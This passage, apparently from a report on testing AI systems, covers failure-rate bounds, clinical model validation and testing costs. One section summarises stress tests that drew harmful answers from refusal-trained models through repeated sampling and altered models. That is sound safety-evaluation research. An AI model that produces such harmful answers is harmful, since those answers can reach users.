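Raji and colleagues complain that debates about AI often skip the "prior question" of whether a system works at all. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would predict from a photograph of someone's face whether they were a criminal, "with no racial bias". There is no plausible way to read criminality from a face, so no improvement could make the software work. It might still pass a robustness test. If its answers stayed the same when the lighting in the photographs was altered, it would lose no accuracy and get a perfect score of 1, which its makers could advertise.

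Other tasks lack adequate data. Software that predicts where crimes will happen needs accurate records of where they have happened, but police records depend on where officers patrol and which victims report crimes. Test data taken from those records have the same gaps, so the software can score well by predicting where police will record crime rather than where it happens.

Testing can therefore make a worthless system look respectable. The procedure that Tan and colleagues propose guards against this to some extent, because it starts by asking whether the system should exist. Raji and colleagues admit that arguments about impossible tasks often rest on contested grounds, so critics may also need evidence of actual failures, which tests can provide. They want adequate assessment to be "a minimum requirement for mass deployment", so they do not oppose a duty to test.

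Developers have a duty not to release some systems, however thoroughly they test them. Even a disastrous test result may not stop a system from being deployed. A face recognition trial by New York's transit authority had a reported error rate of 100 percent, but the programme went ahead.

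## What a finite number of tests can show

No amount of testing can prove complex software free of faults, but tests can put an upper limit on how often it fails. A short calculation gives the number of tests each limit requires. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can tell when a developer has tested enough.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of the requests it receives, and its failures are independent of each other. The chance that it gets n requests right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a tester has run n trials and seen no failure, the 95 percent upper limit on p is the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

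(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. By this rule, 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials.

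A single failure in those 30,000 trials raises the limit to about 1 in 6,300. Even a system that fails once in 100,000 requests, ten times better than the target, has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once during the test. Its developer will be tempted to repeat the test until the system gets through without a failure, so the number of trials and of permitted failures should be set beforehand.

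Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does and how many people use the system. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, one failure per 10,000 messages would mean more than 250,000 failures a day.

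The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use, that somebody judges the results correctly, and that the system does not change. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) takes these assumptions from the older theory of software reliability.

Suppose a tester writes 3,000 requests and spells each in ten ways, for a total of 30,000 trials. If the system always gets all ten spellings of a request right or all ten wrong, only 3,000 of those trials are independent, and the limit is 1 in 1,000. If the person or program judging the answers misses half of the failures, the limit doubles.

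Small groups need extra trials, as they do in a hospital's local test. If 1 percent of users write in a dialect, 30,000 representative trials include about 300 in that dialect, so a result with no failures shows only that the failure rate for those users is below 1 in 100.

### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years.

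Even this is optimistic, because cars exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20 percent requires about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really are 20 percent safer than people, the developer would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing it, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release.

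Less severe failures are much easier to test for because they are more common. Human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that the fleet crashes no more often than they do. The fleet could drive that far in a month, and the same test for injuries would take two months. Requiring this kind of evidence would be reasonable for crashes but impossible to satisfy for deaths. The crash record cannot simply replace the missing evidence about deaths, because a car might have fewer minor collisions than a human driver but more fatal ones.

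A larger fleet can cover the same distance in less time. With 10,000 cars, 275 million miles would take about six and a half weeks, but a developer with that many cars on public roads has more or less deployed them already. If it updates the software during testing, the earlier miles also provide less evidence about the current version.

### Nearly ten million combinations

Random trials mostly repeat common conditions, so a tester may prefer to list the conditions and try them deliberately. The list grows very quickly, though. If inputs vary along ten dimensions, such as spelling, dialect and length, and each dimension has five levels, the number of combinations is

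5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

At one second per test, trying each combination once would take 113 days, and an eleventh dimension would make that five times as long. Testing each combination once may not be enough, since a language model can answer the same request differently each time.

Pairwise coverage takes fewer tests because it requires only that every level of each dimension appear at least once with every level of each other dimension. Ten dimensions with five levels each form 45 pairs with 25 combinations per pair, or 1,125 combinations in all. Each test covers 45 of these, one for each pair, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all.

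A pairwise test set would include a dialect combined with a misspelling, but it might miss a failure that also requires a long message. Fifty tests can include at most 6,000 of the 15,000 combinations of three levels. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) makes this objection to a pairwise method for neural networks, because real systems typically involve interactions among more than two inputs. A pairwise list also ignores order, which affected the results when Romanou and colleagues applied two alterations in succession.

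Some testers instead measure neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (its small computing units) that at least one test activates. Marijan and Gotlieb report that a tester can easily reach full neuron coverage while the network remains vulnerable to trivial adversarial examples. Customers would therefore learn very little from a developer's claim of 100 percent neuron coverage.

Testers can also reduce the number of tests by ranking them by risk. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that a self-driving car would do little harm by misclassifying a can in the street but could kill someone by misclassifying a pedestrian. Ranking directs effort to the most harmful failures, but people can only rank the failures they have thought of. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b many versions of a word problem about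 coloured balls. About 82 percent of its failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, a value nobody would have listed in advance as dangerous.

Finally, a developer can promise less by limiting the operating conditions it supports. If it supports only three of the five levels in each dimension, 59,049 combinations remain. Conditions outside that range are untested, so somebody has to keep the system from being used in them. The system might detect and refuse unsupported inputs, but then the detector needs testing too.

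Limiting a system to a narrower range of conditions may not make rare failures any easier to test for. Kalra and Paddock note that a car restricted to certain conditions needs a different human benchmark. If people have half as many deaths per mile in those conditions, the car would need 550 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that it meets the benchmark.

### Searching for failures and proving their absence

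Random sampling, worst-case search and formal verification, which replaces trials with a mathematical proof, give different kinds of evidence:

| Method | What a failure tells the tester | What a clean result tells the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from actual use | Roughly how often the system fails, once there are enough failures | The failure rate is probably below 3/n |
| Worst-case search | The system can fail in this way, perhaps very rarely | Little, unless the search was thorough |
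| Formal verification | The property is false for this input | The property holds for every input in the stated set |

Zhao compares sampling to a driving test and searching for failures to a driving lesson. The examiner wants to know how the learner normally drives, while the instructor makes the learner repeat whatever goes badly. A search usually finds more faults than sampling does, but the number of faults it finds is a poor guide to how often the system fails.

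In an old study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults examined each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A developer could therefore fix a hundred faults and leave its users hardly better off. Rare faults may still be worth finding if they could kill someone or if an attacker can trigger them at will.

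A search may find nothing because it tried the wrong inputs. DeepFool, a method Marijan and Gotlieb describe, looks for the smallest change to an input that alters the model's answer. It repeatedly approximates the model with a simpler, linear one and moves the input towards the nearest point where the answer would change. Because it takes whichever step looks best at the time, it may miss a smaller change in another direction.

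Formal verification avoids this problem. A verifier looks for the kind of proof that makes a model certifiably robust on an input x:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is again the limit on the change. It may find the proof, find a counterexample, or run out of time. Marijan and Gotlieb report that Reluplex, an early verifier, worked only on small networks. The problem it solves is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Their survey mostly covers methods from before 2020, so its account of size limits is history.

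Such a proof shows only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. In principle, a verifier could prove that a translation system renders every slight variant of "good morning" as "hurt them".

Testing every variant on a short list, such as the pronouns, gives the same guarantee without a verifier, but only if the system always returns the same answer to the same input. Otherwise, the developer has to repeat each test, and the rule of three again limits what the results can show.

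### Why equal scores can hide different models

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues found that models with nearly equal held-out scores performed differently under stress tests, a problem they called underspecification.

Suppose the skin-lesion model that relied on surgical ink is tested on 10,000 held-out images, and only 10 of them show a cancer that no doctor had marked. The model would get those ten wrong and, all else being equal, score 0.1 percentage points lower than a model that had learned to recognise the cancer. Chance in the selection of images typically moves a score of 95 percent by about 0.2 points, so the developer would have no reason to notice the difference. In a clinic where nobody has marked the skin, the model that relies on ink could fail on most of the cancers.

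Stress-test results apply only to the trained model that was tested. A developer that retrains on the same data with a new random seed can't assume that the new model will pass the tests the old one passed, even if the held-out score is unchanged.

### Estimating rare failures of language models

A typical test of a language model finds no failure of the kind its developer fears most. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes models that usually complete 2,000 runs without the security failure under study. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 667. Finding out whether additional training had made the failure rarer would take a few hundred thousand runs.

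Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from fewer runs. Many use importance sampling, in which the tester deliberately draws failure-prone cases too often and then corrects for it:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ f(zᵢ) × P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ).

Here f is 1 if the system fails on case zᵢ and 0 otherwise, P is the chance of drawing that case in ordinary sampling, and Q is the chance of drawing it in the tester's sampling. If the tester draws problems containing 2/7 ten times as often as ordinary sampling would, each failure on them counts as a tenth of a failure.

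Kim, Gu and colleagues tested three small models on nine templates for school mathematics problems, making about 100,000 versions of each template by changing the names and numbers. A program started with random versions, then over ten rounds increasingly drew the values that had appeared in failures. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to estimate the failure rate equally precisely. It usually needed less than half as many runs, though sometimes there was no reduction.

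The estimates distinguished between models that ordinary accuracy scores would not. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025 percent of problems and Qwen2.5-Math on 0.061 percent, although both were more than 99.9 percent accurate. The method helps only if failures cluster on a few inputs, and the researchers left out cases with too few failures to estimate. They also counted the majority vote of several answers as the model's answer, so a user who asks only once would probably see more frequent and less clustered failures.

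Asking a model each question only once can also mislead a tester. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. The most likely answer from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of requests produced at least one harmful answer.

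They then sampled from altered versions of the models that misbehaved more often, and reweighted the results. This let them estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, roughly 10 to 20 times fewer than direct sampling needs. But harmless rewordings of a request could change the rate of misbehavior by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the rate for another. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside evaluator with an ordinary account doesn't have.

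A developer can also try to forecast failures from a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the chance that each test request would produce an unwanted behaviour. They then used the ten highest chances to extrapolate to larger numbers of requests. If p is the highest chance to expect among n requests, −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with log n, and they extended this line.

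Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for a warning but too imprecise for a guarantee, since the true value behind a forecast of 1 in 10,000 could be 1 in 1,000. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. They also assume that future requests come from the same population as the test requests, and a determined attacker has every reason to send requests that don't.

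Estimates become less reliable as failures become rarer. Liu and colleagues tested a very small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Their method pauses the model partway through writing and generates more continuations of the drafts most likely to turn toxic. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and its average over 40 runs was close to the true rate. However, the spread between runs was larger than the rate, so a developer who ran it only once could get an estimate far from the true rate.

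*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in small models. Some methods found no failing inputs and so gave an estimate of exactly zero. The best method depended on whether overestimating or underestimating the probability was worse. Someone auditing for catastrophic failures may prefer a method that tends to overestimate their probability, even if another is more accurate on average.

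Agents are even harder to test because each step depends on what happened earlier, which means the steps of a task are not independent trials. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives this as one reason why standard statistical limits do not apply directly. A tester can avoid this problem by counting a whole task as one trial and resetting the agent afterwards, but 30,000 trials then require 30,000 complete tasks.

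Current tests of agents are much smaller. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent on that task. Pan and colleagues say that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, so one overall rate could hide the catastrophic ones. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion by direct sampling would take three billion clean runs.

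### What a reasonable duty could require

A developer can support a specific claim about its system's reliability, even though it can't prove that the system never fails. Zhao wants such claims to name the version, the users, the conditions and the remaining uncertainty. For example, the developer of an essay scorer might report that it tested version 3 on 30,000 essays typical of Singapore's students and no spelling variant changed a mark, so spelling variants probably affect the marks of fewer than 1 in 10,000 such essays.

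The highest acceptable failure rate determines how large the test must be. If that rate is r, the developer needs about 3/r trials without a failure, or more trials if the test allows some failures. Someone still has to choose r, and Tan and colleagues propose that experts and the people affected do so. Once they have chosen it, a developer or a court can tell whether the test was large enough.

Sampling is poor at finding rare, severe failures, so it should not be a developer's only duty. It is also reasonable to require the developer of a high-risk system to search deliberately for its worst failures, check every variant on any short list, and run new stress tests whenever it retrains the model. Where importance sampling works, the developer can use it to estimate some failure rates that are too low for direct sampling to measure, though the evidence so far comes mostly from small models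 and single answers.

For some failures, no feasible test before release will be large enough. The developer then has to limit the harm an undetected failure can do, or release the system gradually. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in.

A shop with an agent that issues refunds could test it by having staff approve the first 30,000. The requests would come from the shop's own customers, and staff could stop a wrong refund before any money leaves. If staff check carefully and find no wrong refunds, the shop can put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000 and let the agent issue small refunds alone. Staff should keep approving large refunds, because if only 300 of the 30,000 were large, the agent might still get 1 in 100 of those wrong.

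## Whether a developer's test results hold where the system is used

The shop's 30,000 refund requests came from its own customers, so the results apply where the agent is used. A developer usually tests on data from somewhere else. Hospitals offer good evidence on whether a developer's results hold where a system is used, because hundreds of them use the same prediction tools from one supplier, Epic. Epic gives its customers accuracy figures for each tool, and researchers at many hospitals have measured the tools' accuracy on their own patients.

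Most of them report the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the silent trial of the kidney model. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a hospital's choice of alert threshold does not change it.

Staff who answer the alerts care more about positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. If a tool flags 100 patients and 13 of them have the condition, its PPV is 0.13.

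### Epic's figures and outside figures

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, collected 22 studies of Epic's tools covering more than 2.3 million patients. For five tools they had enough studies to calculate a pooled average:

| Tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled outside AUROC | Lowest and highest outside results |
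|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 and 0.85 |
| Sepsis model, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 and 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 and 0.76 |
| End-of-life index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 and 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 and 0.65 |

The deterioration index, which predicts death on the ward or an unplanned move to intensive care, performed about as well in outside testing as Epic reported. So did a tool that predicts deaths in intensive care, though only one outside study tested it (0.89 against Epic's 0.90). Epic's figure for the end-of-life index, one of the two models in Stanford's audit, was almost as high, but that index did much worse when tested. A hospital that saw only Epic's figures could not have told which tools would perform as reported.

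An accurate average can also mislead a particular hospital. In one study, the deterioration index's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals. Patel and colleagues estimate that chance explains at most 7 percent of the variation between sites for any of the five tools.

Part of the gap for the end-of-life index comes from the choice of patients. Two of its three outside studies included only people with cancer, and found AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. Patients are harder to rank by risk when all of them are seriously ill. The third study followed 215,731 people aged 65 or older and found 0.82, much closer to Epic's 0.89.

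### Why the first sepsis model fell short

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive it if treatment starts early. In 2021 Michigan researchers reported an AUROC of 0.63 for Epic's first sepsis model, based on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. This was lower than Epic had claimed, and the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to two of Epic's choices. Epic had identified sepsis patients from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had used a different definition and that its analysis wasn't wrong.

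The model's score depends heavily on when its predictions are made. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that scored the same model at the same hospital, using the records of 77,000 adults. The AUROC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders a blood culture usually suspects an infection already. The researchers think the model was picking up that suspicion from the records, much as the skin-lesion model picked up the surgical ink. A hospital that wants early warning gains little from such a model, even though the 0.87 was calculated correctly.

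Epic disputed the 2021 study. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company as saying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team but not for ward doctors and nurses, and that each health system has to set its own. At the threshold in the study, the model raised alerts for 18 percent of patients and still missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Epic's reply supports local testing more than it supports the company's own figures, because a hospital needs its own data to choose a threshold.

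The model's accuracy also depended on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. This goes against the worry that models do worst at community hospitals, which usually treat less complicated cases. But the type of hospital doesn't reliably predict accuracy either. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that at two county emergency departments in Houston, the model caught only 14.7 percent of sepsis cases within six hours of an alert. Half of its alerts for sepsis patients came after sepsis had begun.

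### The second sepsis model

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can fine-tune on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems on 227,091 encounters, meaning emergency visits or hospital stays. All four had fine-tuned the model first. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases:

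| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Oregon's result falls in that range, Michigan's is just below it, and the other two are above it. The new version also performed better than the old one at every site.

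One reason for caution is that the alerts were live. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so some alerts may have caused patients to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. Two silent tests in the Boston area also produced similar AUROCs. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues measured 0.89 for a locally trained version (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues measured 0.86 without local tuning (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

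The thresholds carried over between hospitals much less well than the AUROC did. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases, while Michigan's threshold of 14 would have given Emory's staff more false alarms. Epic could not have given both hospitals the right threshold in advance.

### How a good ranking still brings false alarms

The PPV depends on the model's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags), its specificity (the share of patients without the condition that it does not flag), and the incidence of the condition (how common it is).

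PPV = (sensitivity × incidence) / [sensitivity × incidence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − incidence)]

For Michigan this gives

(0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) ≈ 0.13.

Out of 10,000 encounters, 410 involve sepsis, and the model flags 246 of them. It also flags 17 percent of the other 9,590, which is about 1,630 false alarms. The model ranks patients fairly well, but patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 23 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces many more false alarms than correct alerts.

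Although MetroHealth had the best AUROC, its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. At Oregon's incidence, MetroHealth's sensitivity and specificity would have given a PPV of about 0.5. To predict what share of alerts will be correct at a hospital, a developer needs to know how common the condition is there.

Michigan's figures also leave out 30 percent of its sepsis cases. These patients met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that period. Counting these cases as missed lowers the share of sepsis cases the model caught from 60 percent to about 42 percent.

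The results so far count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and can raise repeated alerts. Tuttle and colleagues compared two ways of counting on the same 31,951 hospital stays. They first counted by patient, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay if the patient never developed it. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked every hour of each stay for whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

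Which count is more useful depends on what the hospital does with an alert. If staff put a flagged patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, counting patients makes sense, but counting alerts is more useful when a nurse has to stop work for each one.

Hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later, correct ones. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the model with muting on.

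### What counts as a case

Dutta and colleagues scored one set of predictions against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition most common in research, 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality rules, and 0.85 under one the US public health agency uses for surveillance. The Medicare-based definition gave the highest AUROC but not the highest PPV. It identified fewer than half as many sepsis cases as the research definition, so more of the alerts counted as false.

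The choice of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and few of those patients were likely to have sepsis. The AUROC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when only patients admitted from the emergency department were counted. A developer could therefore raise its published figure by including more people with minor complaints, without improving the model.

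### Other models, and code that passes its tests

Epic is not unusual. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review of models that predict kidney injury, finds that external results were no better than internal ones in nearly every study that reported both. One model had an AUROC of 0.911 in development and between 0.760 and 0.865 at four other sites. But some models perform well at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a sepsis model from Duke University's health system in the emergency departments of a community health system in Ohio, where its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

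A model may also be worth using even if it performs worse than the vendor reported. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports that a model performed worse than the vendor's figures at two children's emergency departments, but children with sepsis received their first fluids almost 17 minutes sooner after the departments introduced it. The study compared the periods before and after, so something else may have caused part of the improvement.

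SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark that gives AI agents real problems from open-source software projects and checks their solutions with automated tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human-written changes, so METR adjusted the AI scores for their inconsistency. After this adjustment, they would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. Some changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others were too badly written to accept.

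The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a project's automated tests can also be too strict, because they often check for one particular fix and may reject other valid ones. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked. As with sepsis, much of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as success, which a larger test of the same kind would not have revealed.

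### Why both tests are needed

Hospitals could discover that the first sepsis model was weak, but only Epic could change its design. Epic had chosen the billing codes and let the model use antibiotic orders as a clue. It could have found the problem before the 2018 release by testing at several different hospitals and counting only the predictions made before treatment. That test would have been more useful than having hundreds of hospitals discover the problem themselves, most of them while already using the model.

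The developer's test is also the only one available when a hospital decides what to buy. To help with that decision, the developer should report, along with the AUROC, how a case was defined, which predictions were counted, what kinds of patients were included and the result at each site. Epic's figures for the first sepsis model would have looked much less impressive with a note that they included predictions made after doctors had begun to act. Outsiders also have difficulty checking these figures, because Patel and colleagues cite them from documents that only Epic's customers can open.

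Even when the developer's test is good, a hospital still has to find its own threshold and positive predictive value, which it can do with a silent run on its own patients. Fine-tuning makes local testing more necessary because the tuned model differs somewhat from the one the developer tested. Before testing locally, a hospital can look at results from places with similar patients. A large cancer centre that did this would have expected less from the first sepsis model than Epic's figures suggested.

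Health care organisations do not always act on good evidence. More than 100 were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study and nearly three after Epic released the better version.

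## What testing costs and how much of it is justified

When a developer and all its customers test the same model, each has to pay for test data, experts to supply the right answers, computers to run the tests, and staff to plan them and interpret the results. Testing may also delay the product, and every update means repeating some of the work.

### Data and computing

In 2021 Tan and colleagues cited a price of $60,000 for 96,000 hand-written question-answer pairs, or about 63 cents a pair. They thought building a separate set for every kind of variation would be prohibitively expensive, which is one reason they wanted a program to generate the variants. That price is for answers an ordinary reader can write, and expert work such as a radiologist's outline of a tumour costs far more.

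Running tests on AI agents is now a large expense too. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that a public comparison of agents spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, or $1.84 per attempt. Running everything eight times to measure the agents' consistency would cost about $320,000. Grading adds to the cost. On PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce 20 research papers, an AI grader costs $66 per paper, and a stronger grader would cost about $830.

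*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that running one of three leading models once through one of five benchmarks cost between $64 and $2,270 as of June 2026. Claude 5 cost $715 on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or $1.43 per task. Testing its robustness with ten wordings of each task and five attempts at each wording would cost about $36,000. At the same price per task, the 30,000 trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would cost about $43,000, not counting the cost of obtaining the tasks.

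Many tests are much cheaper. A typical 15-minute *Brittlebench* run on an open-weight model would cost about 63 cents at the $2.50 an hour that Hugging Face assumes for a high-end graphics processor. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. The cost depends heavily on the model. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), input text for Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much as input text for Gemini 2.0 Flash in September 2025.

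Published costs can also be badly wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the price of one 50-task run from the amount of text the model had processed and got $41.76, while the published figure was $489.29. The two calculations treated stored, reused text differently.

A team that is still adjusting an agent may run the same benchmark dozens of times. Shi and colleagues built a program that stops a run once it can predict whether the agent will succeed, which saved 13 to 26 percent of the steps. Its predictions were right 89 to 97 percent of the time, which is accurate enough for comparing agents but not for finding a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs. Hugging Face reports that shrinking ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks to their most informative questions can cut their cost by a factor of 100 to 200 with little change in how the models rank, but the questions left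 out may well include those that would reveal a rare failure.

### Staff, paperwork and delay

The best official estimates of the other costs concern the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law whose heaviest requirements apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and student assessment. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated the cost of complying with the planned law for an average AI system worth €170,000. Work on robustness and accuracy would cost €10,733, covering 79 hours of staff time, €5,000 of outside security testing and a twentieth of a data scientist's year. All five sets of requirements would cost €29,277 a year, or 17 percent of the system's value, including work that careful companies already do.

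The testing estimate looks low. Only about 40 of the 79 hours are for robustness, and those hours must cover adversarial examples, other flaws in the model, sessions with outside experts and trials in real conditions. Stanford's audit of two finished models took more than 57 hours per model. Renda and colleagues also collected testing fees for other regulated products, which ranged from €100 to €1 million and averaged €10,000. Experts told them that this average was probably too low for AI because no common test procedures existed.

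Paperwork costs far more than testing in these estimates. A company with 50 employees and no formal quality management system would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in its first year to build one and get a single product approved, which is 20 to 30 times the estimate for robustness and accuracy. The Center for Data Innovation has quoted up to €400,000 for a small business. CEPS (2021), the think tank whose researchers led the study, called that figure too high. The €400,000 is close to the top of the study's range for a company of 100 people that starts without a quality system, so we can infer little from it about the price of a robustness test.

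The study left out losses from delay. If testing delays a product's release by three months, a developer that would have earned €50,000 a month from it loses up to €150,000 of early income, and any patients it would have helped must wait longer for it. The developer can reduce these losses by testing during development, or by releasing the product first for uses where mistakes do little harm.

The European Commission's own figures were lower. Its *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* lists €6,000 to €7,000 per application for complying with the main requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The internal board gave the impact assessment a negative opinion. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated EU-wide compliance costs of €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4 to 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI, with verification adding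 another 2 to 5 percent.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act to make compliance cheaper. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) had estimated that the proposed changes would save €297 million to €433 million a year. More than half of even the higher figure would come from dropping the duty to make sure that staff understand AI, which the Commission assumed would save 222,750 companies €1,000 each on training. Another €68 million to €204 million would come from postponing the high-risk rules until technical standards were ready, because companies expected to pay about a third more without the standards. None of the listed savings came from requiring fewer robustness tests.

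These claims are doubtful. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) notes that the Commission made no separate impact assessment and conceded that the Act's original cost estimates might be too low. The final law softened the training duty instead of removing it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so companies may not save the full €1,000. The law firm adds that the later deadlines do not materially reduce the work.

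### Learned Hand's formula

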